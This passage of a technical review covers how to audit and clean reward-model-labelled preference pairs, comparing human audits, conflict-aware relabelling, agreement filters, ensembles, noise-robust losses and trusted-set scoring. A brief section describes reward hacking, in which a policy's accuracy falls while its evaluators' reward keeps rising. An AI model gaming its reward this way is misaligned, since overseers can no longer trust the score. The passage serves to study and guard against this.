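Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, describe a method that suits this task. Language models judge every item, and people check some of the items, each chosen with a known probability that never falls below a set minimum. The method sends more checks to items where human answers are hard to predict, then weights the results. Unlike ordinary confidence intervals, its intervals stay valid even if a developer looks at the results after every label and stops when the interval is narrow enough. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people compare chatbots' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the best competing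 method.

*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen et al., 2025) used LURE to measure how well language models classify text. LURE typically cut the estimation error by 25 to 50% compared with random sampling. It did badly in one case, on film reviews, because of wrong reference labels. Of the 45 examples with the highest loss, 75% were mislabelled, and the method recovered once the researchers removed the high-loss examples. The model that guided the selection was probably confident about those reviews and gave them a low chance of being selected, so any mislabelled review that was selected had both a large loss and a large weight. Careless human labels could distort a preference audit in the same way.

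### Small probabilities and the cost of labels

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in a single audit. In the example, the sample includes, on average, two of the 40 small-gap errors, and each counts as 20 in the estimate. If the sample contained none of them, the estimate would be about 11%, and if it contained four, about 19%.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, predict every label with a model and use human labels to correct the predictions. Each item adds to the variance of the estimate in proportion to its squared prediction error times (1/π − 1), where π is the item's probability of being selected for human labelling. That factor is 0.25 when π is 0.8 and 19 when π is 0.05, so the same prediction error adds 76 times as much variance at the lower probability. In a test on survey data about presidential approval, model-guided selection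 did worse than random selection because the model's uncertainty estimates were poor. A blend of the two, with the mix chosen to minimise the estimated variance, did better than either.

Another remedy is to divide the pool into groups and sample at random within each. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that adapted versions of LURE failed to beat random sampling on four benchmarks where models write out their answers, because a few large weights dominated the estimate. They instead grouped questions by a smaller model's uncertainty and took more from groups where results were likely to vary. This achieved the same precision with an average of 22.9% fewer labels.

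The next table applies the idea to the pool of 1,000. The typical error is the standard deviation of the estimated error rate.

| How the 260 checks are divided | Large-gap pairs | Small-gap pairs | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the selection rule picks them | 224 | 36 | 2.7 |
| At random | 73 | 187 | 1.9 |
| Best split | 118 | 142 | 1.6 |

A sample chosen for training is therefore poor for auditing the pool. The best split for auditing still samples large-gap pairs at about twice the rate of small-gap pairs, but the selection rule samples them at 16 times that of small-gap pairs. Finding the best split requires a rough estimate of each group's error rate, which a small pilot audit could provide.

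Predictions from a second model can reduce the error further. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine LURE with such predictions for the whole pool, so human labels mainly have to measure what the predictions miss. In a preference audit, the predictions could be another judge's verdicts on every pair. As long as the method's reliance on the predictions is fixed, bad predictions don't bias the estimate, though they can increase its variance. The tests used tabular and image data, so it is unknown how much the method would help with preference pairs.

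The number of human labels needed depends mostly on the precision wanted and, for a large pool, hardly at all on the pool's size. With random checks and a true error rate of 15%, estimating the rate to within 5 points takes about 200 labels, and to within 2 points about 1,200. Either is far less work than relabelling a dataset of 60,000 pairs, and the developer can also use the corrected labels for training.

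But people make mistakes too, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that those mistakes add further uncertainty to an audit. If two labellers agree 75% of the time, the top of the range that Melo and colleagues report, and their mistakes are independent, each is wrong about 15% of the time. An audit with one person labelling each pair would then report an error rate of about 25% for a reward model whose true rate is 15%. A developer who knows how often people err can correct for this if their mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's. If people and the reward model both prefer the same confident wrong answers, the audit counts those labels as correct, whatever weights are used.

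## Which other safeguards carry over?

Corrective weights can undo the effect of selection, and audits can measure how many labels are wrong, but neither removes wrong labels from the training data. A developer can deal with those labels by asking people to judge the doubtful pairs, dropping those pairs, or training in a way that makes wrong labels less damaging. Researchers have tested versions of all three, though rarely on pairs that a reward model both selected and labelled.

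### Asking people about disagreements

*Targeting Misalignment*, by Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, uses two measures of conflict between the policy and the reward model to decide which responses people should judge.

The first is the proxy-policy alignment conflict score, or PACS, which applies to a single response. The method samples several responses to a prompt from the policy (eight in the main runs) and scores them with the reward model. It expresses each reward as a distance from the prompt's average, in standard deviations, and does the same with the log-probability that the policy gives each response. PACS is the size of the difference:

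PACS = | (r − mean of r) / σ_r − (log π − mean of log π) / σ_π |

A response whose reward is 1.5 standard deviations above average and whose log-probability is 0.5 standard deviations below average has a PACS of 2. Without the absolute value, the difference between two responses' scores would be a policy-reward gap, with the reward and log-probability margins each divided by their own standard deviation for that prompt.

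The second measure compares whole rankings. It takes the number of response pairs that both models put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total. Eight responses form 28 pairs, so agreement on 20 of them gives (20 − 8) / 28 = 0.43. The paper calls this the Kendall-Tau distance, but higher values mean closer agreement, and +1 means complete agreement.

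A prompt goes to people if its rank measure is below one threshold and its average PACS is above another. If more prompts qualify than the budget allows, those with the highest average PACS go first. The reward model then trains on people's answers, the policy trains against the improved reward model with reinforcement learning, and the cycle can repeat.

The PACS threshold is hard to meet. The average of PACS squared over a prompt's responses is 2(1 − ρ), where ρ is the correlation between the rewards and the log-probabilities. A prompt's average PACS can exceed 1.6, the strictest threshold in the safety tests, only if ρ is below −0.28, so the two models must tend to rank the responses in opposite orders.

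PACS can also be high for uninteresting reasons. If all eight responses are about equally good, dividing by a tiny standard deviation turns trivial differences in reward into large ones. The log-probabilities are also summed over the whole response, so longer responses tend to have lower ones. A reward model that rightly scores a longer answer higher will then conflict with the policy because of length alone.

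Liu, Khajavi and colleagues divide conflicts into two kinds. In cases of complementary knowledge, the reward model has learned something that the policy hasn't, and training on its scores would help. In cases of shared ignorance, neither model has learned enough, and the reward model may push the policy towards a bad response or away from a good one. PACS can't distinguish between the two, so the paper recommends treating every strong conflict as a candidate for checking. Both kinds involve disagreement between the models. If both models instead overrate the same wrong answer, PACS is low and the answer goes unchecked.

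The experiments tested safety on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public set of safety comparisons, and helpfulness on HH-RLHF. The table gives average scores from a separate, stronger reward model. Lower scores are better for safety, and higher scores are better for helpfulness. Labels came from either a strong reward model or GPT-4o.

| Training | Safety, reward model labels | Safety, GPT-4o labels | Helpfulness, reward model labels | Helpfulness, GPT-4o labels |
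|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 3.92 | – | −2.32 | – |
| Random relabelling, loosest threshold | 2.27 | 2.04 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Random relabelling, strictest threshold | −0.64 | −1.46 | 1.03 | 1.06 |
| Conflict-aware relabelling, loosest threshold | 1.59 | 1.31 | 2.33 | 2.35 |
| Conflict-aware relabelling, strictest threshold | −2.90 | −3.53 | 3.36 | 3.31 |

Conflict-aware relabelling beat random relabelling in every comparison. The reward model that supplied the labels also seems to have scored the results, so the GPT-4o columns are the fairer test. The advantage is about as large there.

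However, part of the improvement is unrelated to conflict. A stricter threshold reduces how many pairs the random control uses but doesn't affect which ones, yet the control's safety score improved from 2.27 to −0.64. Too many new labels may have harmed the reward model, or results may vary a lot between runs. At the strictest threshold, with reward model labels, random relabelling achieved 67% of the total improvement on safety and 59% on helpfulness.

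In the safety runs at the loosest threshold, the two conflict measures gave very different results for the trained policy. Its average PACS was 0.0003, which implies almost perfect agreement with the scoring model, but its rank measure was 0.002, which implies none. A policy that gave nearly the same response to a prompt every time could produce both figures, and an average score would not reveal this collapse.

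The set-up also favoured the method. In the safety tests, the training data for the policy and the reward model had only one category of harm in common, so disagreement was a good clue that only one of them had been trained on a category. If the two had similar training, the method would have fewer such differences to exploit. Models stood in for human annotators throughout, so the experiments don't show how well people would handle the cases that are hardest for the two models.

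### What careful human labels add

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used people to help select the preference data in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. The team collected 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million to train a series of reward models.

The pipeline looks for pairs that resemble the reward model's known mistakes, without using the policy. People label a set of pairs, and the reward model predicts those labels. For each pair it gets wrong, the pipeline retrieves up to eight similar pairs from an unchecked pool. For each pair it gets right with probability p, the pipeline retrieves 8(1 − p) pairs, rounded up, so a correct prediction made with 70% confidence leads to three. Several language models then label the retrieved pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.

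This process uses people's labels for comparison, so it can find an error that the policy and the reward model share, if the human-labelled set contains examples of it.

In a one-round test, filtering new data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering with human labels raised it by 2.3 points. In a separate test, the results depended heavily on the resources available to the annotators.

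| How people labelled the pairs | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new labels | 71.0 |
| Saw only the conversation and two responses | 71.4 |
| Also saw guidelines written for each pair | 72.1 |
| Also used search engines, code execution and language models | 74.2 |

A quick human look at each pair therefore helped little. In another check, people working without language model tools matched the project's verified labels on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones, while language models alone matched them on 75% and 63%.

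Fewer than 20 annotators produced about 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for roughly nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per label. A large developer could afford this, but it is far slower than scoring pairs with a reward model. The labels also weren't fully independent of models. Language models drafted the guidelines, and annotators could consult language models but had to make the final judgment themselves. The tests above measured reward models on benchmarks, so they don't show whether a policy trained with those reward models stops making a particular error.

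### Keeping pairs on which two sources agree

The second stage of the Skywork pipeline involved no people. One of its filters kept a pair only if the existing label agreed with a reward model trained solely on human-checked data, and also with either the language model judges or the main reward model. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared a two-model filter of this kind with human judgments, 14% of the labels it kept were wrong.

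BeeS, the selection method that Deng and colleagues propose in *Less is More*, applies the same idea to explicit and implicit margins. It takes implicit margins from their lightly trained DPO model and explicit margins from a reward model, and converts each margin m into a probability that the label is right:

p = (m − L) / (U − L)

Margins below L count as L and those above U count as U. Deng and colleagues set L at −2 and chose U so that very few pairs exceeded it. For two sources, the combined probability is

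P(label is right) = p₁p₂ / [ p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) ]

Combining two sources multiplies their odds. If each gives the label odds of 3 to 1, the combined odds are 9 to 1, and the probability rises from 75% to 90%.

The invented version of the Zulu pair, in which the explicit margin is 6.2 for the wrong answer and the policy is undecided, shows how BeeS differs from M_AP. If U is 8 for both sources, the explicit margin gives a probability of 0.82 and the implicit margin of zero gives 0.2. Together they give 0.53, so the pair ranks below one with two margins of 4, which gets 0.69. M_AP put the mislabelled pair near the top because it did not treat the policy's indecision as evidence against the label, as BeeS does.

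The multiplication in BeeS is valid only if the two sources make independent errors, given whether the label is right. If both have learned the same preference for confident answers, the second source adds no information, so the probability that the label is right stays at 75% even though BeeS calculates 90%.

BeeS also loses one of its two checks when the reward model labels the pairs itself, because only the implicit margin can then contradict a label. In most of Deng and colleagues' tests, the reward model didn't label the pairs.

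The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B models trained on 6,000 pairs, or about 10% of UltraFeedback. In the "New responses" version, Llama wrote the responses and PairRM labelled them.

| Training pairs | UltraFeedback, base model | UltraFeedback, chat model | New responses, base model | New responses, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 12.3 | 22.7 | 11.6 | 31.5 |
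| Largest explicit margins | 16.6 | 26.3 | 21.1 | 35.1 |
| Largest implicit margins | 19.3 | 29.7 | 18.9 | 33.7 |
| BeeS | 19.5 | 30.0 | 21.7 | 36.4 |
| All pairs | 17.3 | 28.6 | 19.9 | 32.3 |

Deng and colleagues summarise their results as gains of 3 to 8 points over training on all the pairs, across several model families. The length-adjusted gains range from 0.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to 8.0 for a Mistral model.

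BeeS beats the better single source by only 0.2 to 1.3 points in the table, but the better source isn't always the same one, so combining them protects a developer who doesn't know which to trust. The gain was much larger on summaries, where the BeeS model won 83% of comparisons, compared with 66% for models trained on the largest explicit margins and 31% for those trained on the largest implicit margins. GPT-4 models judged all these comparisons.

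### What each choice loses

BeeS discards many of the disputed pairs that Liu, Khajavi and colleagues would send to people. The invented pool of 1,000 pairs from the previous section has 150 wrong labels, 110 of them among the 280 pairs with large gaps. If people always label correctly, the options compare as follows for that pool.

| What the developer does | Pairs left | Wrong labels left | Share wrong |
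|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Has people relabel 280 random pairs | 1,000 | 108 | 11% |
| Has people relabel the 280 large-gap pairs | 1,000 | 40 | 4% |
| Drops the 280 large-gap pairs | 720 | 40 | 6% |

Dropping the disputed pairs cleans the labels almost as well as having people check them, and it avoids the expense of checking. But it removes 170 pairs on which the reward model was right and the policy was wrong or unsure. The policy had the most to learn from those pairs, and without them it is likely to keep making the same mistakes.

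The better choice depends on which model is more often right. If a reward model trained on chat has labelled mathematics problems, many of its disputed labels will be wrong, and dropping them loses little. If the reward model is accurate on the subject and the policy isn't, dropping the disputed labels loses the benefit of the reward model. Human checks are worth paying for when neither model is clearly more accurate. Neither option affects the 40 wrong labels among the small-gap pairs, which include any mistake that both models make with equal confidence.

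### Ensembles of reward models

A developer can also average the scores of several reward models. If the models make different mistakes, averaging reduces the effect of each one.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested how different the models need to be. They pretrained five language models from scratch, changing only the random seed, and made five reward models from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two reward models with different pretraining picked different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time. Reward models with the same pretraining tended to overrate each other's top-ranked responses.

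Ensembles of five reward models outperformed single reward models, and they worked better when each member was pretrained separately. But all members still shared some errors. Policies trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and chat assistants overused formulaic answer formats. Separate pretraining is also expensive, and most developers build on a few public base models, so their ensembles will usually be the less effective kind, whose members share pretraining.

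*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, by Afrin and Shihab (2026), gives a formula for what correlated errors cost. If J reward models have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, their average is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent models. In one of their tests, four reward models were worth about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, no number of extra models would be worth more than 1.8 independent ones.

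In the simplified model of true margins and errors, replacing the single reward model with an ensemble equivalent to 1.5 independent models would reduce the share of wrong labels in the pool from 15% to 12%. With a fully trained policy, it would reduce the share of wrong labels on pairs with a gap of two standard deviations from 33% to 28%.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that reward models' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share. Suppose every model scores confident answers 2 points too high. The scores would be the same if confident answers really were 2 points better. No calculation on those scores, including any measure of disagreement, can distinguish the two cases, so detecting the error requires evidence other than the scores.

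Afrin and Shihab had a small model write 32 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems, then selected the answer with the highest average score from five reward models. The selected answer was correct 10% of the time, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. This was 2.8 percentage points better than the average for single reward models, and none of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly beat the plain average. They also cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing training examples by ensemble disagreement did no better than random selection.

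Training a policy against an ensemble can still entrench an error that its members share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the members share a bias, the policy converges on what the biased average prefers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a practical example, in which a model trained against several evaluators at first became more accurate at mathematics, but later lost accuracy while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising. The same happened with a single evaluator.

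### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Noise-robust losses keep every pair and change how the policy learns from it. They are designed for random labeling errors, which have a predictable effect.

When one kind of response is always better across a large group of similar pairs, DPO with correct labels would keep widening the implicit margin. If 15% of the labels are reversed at random, the loss is lowest at a margin of log(0.85 / 0.15), or 1.73. The policy still ranks the responses correctly but with less confidence. Deng and colleagues call this effect parameter shrinkage and argue that selecting large margins helps offset it.

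A developer who knows the share of reversed labels, ε, can remove the effect. Write ℓ(m) for the ordinary loss at an implicit margin of m, so that ℓ(−m) is the loss the same pair would have with its label reversed. The corrected loss is

[ (1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m) ] / (1 − 2ε)

When averaged over random label reversals, this loss equals the loss on correct labels. In effect, it increases each label's influence on training to make up for the influence that reversed labels cancel.

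Systematic errors don't cancel out. If the reward model always prefers confident wrong answers, the corrected loss with an ε of 0.15 still treats those labels as 85% reliable. It also pushes the policy towards the wrong answers harder than ordinary DPO does, by 43% at a margin of zero.

Label smoothing, a gentler approach, trains the policy as if each label had a 15% chance of being wrong, so the implicit margin settles at 1.73 instead of growing without limit. This limits the policy's preference for confident wrong answers without reversing it, and limits correct preferences just as much.

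Other losses, such as FocalPO, give less weight to pairs that the policy ranks against their labels. They can protect a policy from a systematic error that it doesn't yet make, but the protection ends once the policy has learned the error, because it then ranks those pairs the same way as the wrong labels.

Selecting pairs by gap also changes ε. In the pool of 1,000, the error rate was 15% overall but 35% among the selected pairs. A correction based on the overall rate would be too weak even if the errors were random. Auditing the selected pairs would give the right average error rate, but not the pattern of errors.

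### Scoring pairs against a trusted set

Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable*, use a second model to separate useful hard examples from bad ones. Their method, RHO-LOSS, first trains a small model on a set of examples held out from the main training data. It then scores each candidate by

loss under the model in training − loss under the held-out model

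and trains on the tenth of each batch with the highest scores. An example that the main model has already learned has a low first loss. One with a random wrong label has a high loss under both models, since nothing in the held-out data predicts it. The highest scores should therefore go to examples that the main model gets wrong and could learn to get right.

Here is how the score would work for invented preference pairs, using the DPO loss. A positive margin means the model agrees with the label.

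| Pair | Policy's margin | Held-out model's margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right label, already learned | 3 | 2 | −0.08 |
| Right label, not yet learned | −1 | 2 | 1.19 |
| Wrong label | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Wrong label, held-out model makes the same error | −3 | 2 | 2.92 |

The third pair would be near the top of a ranking by M_+ if the reward model had given it a large explicit margin, but here it scores zero. But this result depends on the held-out model's confidence. If its margin on that pair were −1 instead of −3, the score would be 1.74, and the mislabeled pair would outrank the useful pair in the second row.

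Mindermann and colleagues' image experiments also show how badly selection by disagreement can go wrong. They compared random selection with selecting the examples with the highest loss, the ones whose labels the model contradicts most. The table gives final accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes.

| Selection rule | Correct labels | 10% of labels changed at random |
|---|---|---|
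| Random | 87% | 85% |
| Highest loss | 90% | 28% |
| RHO-LOSS | 91% | 91% |

The highest-loss rule beat random selection when the labels were correct but performed very badly when one label in ten was wrong. It had picked far more of the wrong labels than random selection did. This is the clearest published demonstration of the danger in gap selection, although the task was image classification and training made many more passes over the data than preference training does.

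RHO-LOSS matched random selection's best accuracy in about one eighteenth of the training steps on a million clothing photographs from the web with naturally noisy labels. The held-out model was only 62% accurate and was trained on a tenth of the same noisy data. It didn't need trustworthy labels, because learning from some random errors doesn't help a model predict others.

A reward model's bias, by contrast, is predictable. If the reward model also labelled the held-out pairs, the held-out model would learn to predict the confident wrong answer, as in the last row of the invented table. The mislabelled pair would then look like the best one to train on. The held-out labels for preference pairs therefore have to come from people, or from another source that doesn't share the bias. Mindermann and colleagues similarly propose investigating whether an unbiased held-out set could remove biases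 from training data.

The trusted set also has to be large enough to include many pairs that reveal the error. If 5% of pairs compare a confident answer with a hedged one, a random sample of 200 human-labelled pairs will include about 10 of them, and a sample of 2,000 will include about 100. A developer who already suspects a particular bias can collect targeted examples of it. Mindermann and colleagues tested the method on images and two text-classification tasks, so nobody yet knows how well it would work on pairs labelled by a reward model.

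### Safeguards compared

In the table, "concentration" means gap selection's tendency to pick the reward model's mistakes, and "shared errors" are mistakes that both the policy and the reward model make.

| Safeguard | Concentration | Wrong labels | Shared errors | What it needs | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective weights | Removed, at least early in training | Not fixed | Not fixed | A known chance of selection for every pair | Strong for measurement, weak for training neural networks |
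| Random share with a human audit | Measured | Fixed only on checked pairs | Found, unless people make them too | A few hundred careful labels | Strong |
| People relabel disputed pairs | Turned to use, since people see those mistakes | Fixed where people are right | Missed | A labelling budget and a policy with different errors | Moderate, with models standing in for people |
| People label pairs, guided by the reward model's known errors | Avoided, since the gap isn't used | Reduced | Found if the human-labelled set includes them | Many careful human labels | Good for reward model accuracy, from one large project |
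| Keep only pairs on which sources agree | Reduced | Reduced | Missed | Two sources with independent errors | Moderate, with language models as judges |
| Reward model ensemble | Slightly reduced | Reduced if the members' errors differ | Reduced only if some members avoid them | Several reward models, ideally with separate pretraining | Strong for a partial benefit |
| Noise-robust loss | Not fixed | Helps with random errors only | Not fixed | The error rate among selected pairs | Strong in theory for random errors, none for systematic ones |
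| Scoring against a trusted set | Reduced | Avoided if the trusted model detects them | Avoided if the trusted labels are free of them | Human labels that cover the reward model's biases | Strong for images with random errors, untested on reward model labels |
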